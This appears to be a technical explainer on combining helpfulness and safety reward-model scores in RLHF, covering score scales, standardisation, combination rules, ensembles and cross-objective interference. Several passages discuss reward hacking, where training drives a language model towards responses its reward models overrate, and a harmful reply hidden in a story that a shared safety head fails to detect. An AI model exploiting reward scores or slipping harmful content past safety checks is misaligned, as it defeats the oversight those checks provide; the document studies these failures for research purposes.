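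If they don't, adding an adapter takes the least compute of the remaining options. *SemiAdapt-Instruct* (2026), which trains adapters for different domains of instruction-following, points out that adding a new one doesn't affect the performance of the others because the base model never changes. The same reasoning applies to reward models as long as the original backbone stays frozen.

The combination rule may need retraining as well. In the system from Namgoong and colleagues, adding a separate model for the smallest dataset took 235 seconds per pass through its data, but training the router over all five datasets took another 2,426 seconds. A fixed weighted sum avoids that training, but the developer still has to choose a weight for the new attribute.

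## What changes when the scores are combined to train a language model?

A weight on a reward score means little unless the developer knows the score's scale. Accuracy tests don't measure scale, because multiplying every score by ten leaves the rankings unchanged. In a sum, though, the multiplied scores count ten times as much. Two pairs of helpfulness and safety reward models can therefore have identical accuracy and still produce very different language models.

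### Why two scores may not be comparable

A Bradley-Terry score has no fixed zero, and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the zero can differ between prompts. A helpfulness model could centre its scores on 5 for one prompt and on −3 for the next.

The loss ties the gap between two responses' scores to the share of annotators who prefer one of them, so gaps for different attributes are not easy to add. If 99% of annotators would pick the safer response in a pair, the best-fitting gap is log 99, or 4.6. If 75% would pick the more helpful one, it is log 3, or 1.1. A plain sum counts the safety difference about four times as much as the helpfulness difference, although the percentages measure how clear a difference is, not how much it matters. Training length also affects the gaps, since a model that already ranks its training pairs correctly can keep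 lowering the loss by moving the scores further apart.

Suppose two separate models score three responses to the serial-killer prompt. Over a large sample of responses, the helpfulness scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, and the safety scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Standardising means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Raw sum | Standardised sum |
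|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reply | 6 | −1 | 5 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Bare refusal | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Refusal that suggests where to get help | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.25 + 2 = 2.25 |

The raw sum ranks the full reply above the bare refusal, and standardising reverses the order entirely because the scores have different spreads. Adding 5 to every helpfulness score would raise all three raw sums by 5 and change no ranking, so different zero points don't affect a ranking based on sums. They do matter when a rule compares a score with a fixed cut-off.

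Researchers now routinely standardise scores, but over different sets of responses. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes running the initial language model on all the training prompts, estimating the mean and spread of each reward model's scores for the responses, and using these to standardise scores during training. *DARC* (2026), a method for choosing among candidate responses, standardises over the candidates for each prompt. Standardising by prompt removes any constant specific to the prompt, but it can magnify noise. With only two candidates, safety scores of 2.01 and 2.00 become 0.71 and −0.71, as would scores of 2 and −1. On a harmless prompt where every response is safe, a meaningless difference in safety could outweigh a real difference in helpfulness.

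It also matters whether rewards are standardised before or after they are added. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, samples several responses to each prompt and standardises their rewards within the group. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding the rewards first can hide how much better one response is than another. For example, with two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, GRPO turns totals of 0 and 1 into −0.71 and 0.71, and does the same to totals of 0 and 2. Standardising each reward before adding gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case, so a response that is better on both rewards is reinforced more strongly. In the paper's experiments with accuracy and length rewards, standardising first raised accuracy on competition mathematics by up to 6.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.3% for a 4-billion-parameter one.

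### What a shared backbone does for the scales

Two Bradley-Terry heads can score on different scales even when they share a backbone. Each head has its own weights, so doubling the safety head's weights doubles every safety score without changing the backbone's vectors. The loss has no term that relates the spread of one head's scores to the spread of the other's.

Regression to a common rating scale helps much more, because it gives both heads the same zero and units. This benefit comes from the labels, so two separate regression models get it too. Eisenstein and colleagues note that developers can combine models trained on labels for individual responses without first adjusting their zero points.

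Even regression heads can produce scores with unequal spreads. A head that can't predict its ratings well gives scores close to the average, because squared error heavily penalizes extreme guesses that turn out wrong. If both attributes' ratings have a standard deviation of 1, a head that explains 64% of the variance produces scores with a standard deviation of 0.8, and a head that explains 16% produces scores with a standard deviation of 0.4. In an equally weighted sum, the less reliable head has half the influence of the other. That may be sensible, but it could also mean that safety counts for less only because its ratings were harder to predict.

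For Bradley-Terry models, Eisenstein and colleagues fix the zero point with a small extra penalty:

η × (score of preferred response + score of other response)²

The penalty pulls the average score of each pair towards zero, which makes scores from several models of the same attribute comparable. But it doesn't create a safety cut-off, because when both responses in a pair are harmful, it encourages the model to score the less harmful one above zero. Safe RLHF solves this problem with safe-or-unsafe labels.

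### How different rules treat a conflicting case

The next table applies four combination rules to the same three responses, using the raw scores.

| Rule | Preferred response | What the rule needs from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted sum | Full reply and helpful refusal tie | Comparable spreads |
| Safety score if it is below 0, otherwise helpfulness score | Helpful refusal | A safety zero that means the same on every prompt, and helpfulness scores comparable with failing safety scores |
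| Constraint on average safety | Helpful refusal, if the multiplier is above 1 | A safety zero that means the same on every prompt |
| Sum of log-probabilities of being good enough | Helpful refusal | A suitable reference score for each prompt and attribute |

The second rule is a simplified version of the switch in *Llama 2*. The full reply fails the cut-off and gets −1, while the refusals get 2 and 3. Subtracting 5 from every helpfulness score doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, but it lowers the refusals to −3 and −2, so the harmful reply, still at −1, scores highest. Meta's use of scores between 0 and 1 limits this problem but doesn't remove it. On an untagged prompt, a response with a safety score of 0.14 would get a higher reward than a safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.04.

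A constraint is less sensitive to the spread of the safety scores, but it does depend on their zero point. If cost is the safety score with its sign reversed, and μ is the multiplier on cost, the full reply gets 6 − μ, the bare refusal 2 + 2μ and the helpful refusal 3 + 2μ. The helpful refusal therefore beats the full reply once μ is above 1. If the developer doubled all the safety scores, half the multiplier would have the same effect, and training could in principle find it. Raising every safety score by 2, however, would make the full reply count as safe, so the multiplier would tend to rise less.

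Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, developed the fourth rule for separate helpfulness and harmlessness models. A raw sum lets a very high score on one attribute make up for a poor score on the other. In their example, one response has a 90% chance of beating a reference response on each of two attributes. Another has a 45% chance on the first attribute and a 99% chance on the second. Converted to Bradley-Terry scores, both total 4.39, so the sum treats them as equally good. Their rule instead adds

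log σ(score − reference score)

for each attribute. This amounts to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.45 for the other.

Their reference for harmlessness is the score of a stock refusal. Their reference for helpfulness is an estimate of the score that only 15% of the starting model's responses to that prompt would exceed. If the helpfulness reference in the serial-killer example is 5 and the safety reference is 2, the full reply gets 0.73 × 0.05 = 0.035, the bare refusal gets 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.024 and the helpful refusal gets 0.12 × 0.50 = 0.060. The rule favours the response that is reasonably good on both attributes. But the full reply still scores higher than the bare refusal, so the rule doesn't guarantee safety when no balanced response is available.

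Wang and colleagues trained two reward models of 220 million parameters on Anthropic's data. The transformed sum improved the language model more than the raw sum did, at every strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the raw sum, the language model usually got worse at either helpfulness or harmlessness. Both runs used separate reward models, so the difference in results came from the combination rule alone.

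A weighted sum of two independent scores cannot express some preferences. In *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, Zhang and colleagues rank responses from best to worst as safe and helpful, safe but unhelpful, harmful and unhelpful, and harmful with detailed help. Helpfulness has to count in favour of a safe response and against a harmful one, which no single weight can do. A weighted sum can produce this ranking only if the safety score already falls steeply as harmful detail increases.

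Weights can also fail when one attribute is much easier to improve than another. Liu and colleagues found that the language model often concentrated on the easier reward regardless of the weights. They had more success with a conditional rule, which gives the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold. Developers can use several of these rules together. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes standardising each reward separately, adjusting which rewards apply to each prompt, and adding a veto against reward hacking.

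### Errors that both scores share

Training pushes a language model towards responses that its reward models overrate, so it matters whether the helpfulness and safety scores are too high for the same responses. Suppose a response hides bomb-making instructions in a story, and the shared backbone's vector reflects only the quality of the story. Both heads use that vector, so the safety head can't detect the instructions and give a low score to offset the high helpfulness score. A separate safety model might have learned to detect them.

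A formula for averaging J scores shows how much independence is worth. If each score's error has variance σ² and the errors have an average correlation of ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

Averaging two scores halves the variance if their errors are independent, but cuts it by only 10% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) express this as an effective number of judges, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), where J is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.5, four judges are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and adding more never raises that number above two. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives a matching limit on accuracy.

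Most of the evidence on this comes from ensembles, groups of reward models that all score the same attribute. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) compared three heads on one backbone with three full models, using the lowest of the three scores as the reward. During PPO with a single reward model, the score from a larger "gold" model rose and then fell. Both ensembles reduced this decline by similar amounts. The reward models were small, and all the prompts came from one instruction dataset. The paper also cites an earlier finding by Gleave and Irving that disagreement between heads on a shared backbone was only weakly related to the model's errors in summarisation.

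A year earlier, Eisenstein and colleagues had tested how independent separately trained models are. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data. The resulting reward models had very similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but when choosing the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different ones more than half the time.

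Ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning. On a summarisation task with the largest reward models, summaries chosen using the ensemble with different pretraining beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. Separate helpfulness and safety models often start from the same pretrained network, so they may share errors too.

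Reward models with different pretraining still shared some errors. After training for helpfulness with an ensemble of these models, about half of the language model's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of the responses in the preference data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of the summaries. All the reward models apparently gave higher scores to lists and longer summaries, so averaging the scores made no difference.

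Those experiments used small models by current standards, but later tests had similar results. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) uses language models to judge responses instead of checking them against known correct answers. Using several judges made the reward smoother, but with enough training, the combined reward still rose while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell. Afrin and Shihab found that four judges from several model families were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. In another of their tests, five judges together chose slightly better answers than single judges, and no special weighting clearly beat a plain average. The language model in that test solved only 3% of the problems, so the small gain may not hold for stronger models.

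Agreement between judges is weak evidence that their scores are correct. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Finding such an error requires outside evidence, such as a known correct answer.

These results are hard to apply to helpfulness and safety. Members of an ensemble all predict the same thing, so a shared mistake usually moves their scores in the same direction. A helpfulness head and a safety head may instead give a feature opposite weights, as in the earlier refusal example. If the backbone wrongly encodes an answer as a refusal, the helpfulness score falls and the safety score rises. Adding the scores partly cancels the two errors, but if the safety score is compared with a threshold instead, the inflated score could let a harmful answer through. Whether shared errors do more damage therefore depends on how the scores are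 combined as well as on the backbone.

### Interference in the trained language model

Objectives can also interfere with each other in the language model itself, however the scores are produced. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) demonstrated this with rewards that share no weights, because simple rules calculate them. On mathematics problems, one reward was for a correct final answer, another for a clear step-by-step layout, and a third for a response shorter than the running average. The table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

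| Rewards used | Final accuracy | Fall from peak accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 505 |
| Accuracy, clarity and conciseness, equally weighted | 0.359 | 0.141 | 113 |

Adding the other two rewards lowered final accuracy by about 18 percentage points. The conciseness reward probably explains much of this. As responses get shorter, their running average length falls, so the model has to write even less to earn the reward. At 113 tokens, it may have too little room to work out the answer. Better reward model backbones could not fix this, because the rules already measured each objective exactly as defined.

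The same rewards interfered more in some language models than in others. Lu and Jiang tried nine established ways of combining objectives, plus one of their own, on three small models. Accuracy suffered in 19 of the 30 runs, and 18 of those used the two Qwen2.5 models. On a Qwen3 model of similar size, only the equally weighted sum caused interference. Size did not explain the difference, since accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A developer who tests two reward-model designs, each on a different language model, could easily mistake the language model's effect for a difference between the designs.

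Lu and Jiang also derive a rule for one small training step:

change in an objective ≈ step size × covariance of its reward with the combined score

The covariance is measured across the language model's current responses to each prompt. It is positive if responses with a higher combined score also tend to do better on that objective.

Under this rule, interference depends partly on the differences in scale discussed earlier. Suppose helpfulness and safety have a correlation of −0.5 across the responses to a prompt, and standard deviations of 1 for helpfulness and 4 for safety. In an equally weighted sum, helpfulness's covariance with the sum is its own variance plus its covariance with safety, or 1 − 0.5 × 1 × 4 = −1, so helpfulness falls. If both scores have a standard deviation of 1, the covariance is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and helpfulness rises. A difference in spread can therefore make a language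 model less helpful even when both reward models rank responses perfectly.

The rule covers only one step and doesn't explain all the experimental results. On the mathematics problems, accuracy fell from its peak even though its covariance with the combined score was almost never negative. The gradients for the objectives didn't conflict strongly either, since their cosines were mostly zero or above.

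Lu and Jiang's own method raises an objective's weight when its covariance drops below a target. With the highest target they tried, the Qwen2.5 model's final accuracy was 0.435, compared with 0.358 for the equally weighted sum, but its responses became less concise. On an instruction-following task, a constraint with an adjustable multiplier gave the best score for following instructions, but conciseness ended at 0.582, below the required 0.85.

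Their one safety experiment can't show whether helpfulness and harmlessness interfere in this way. It used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, but the harmlessness score came from a classifier for toxic language and was already 0.999 before training. The helpfulness score was a word count, capped at 120 words.
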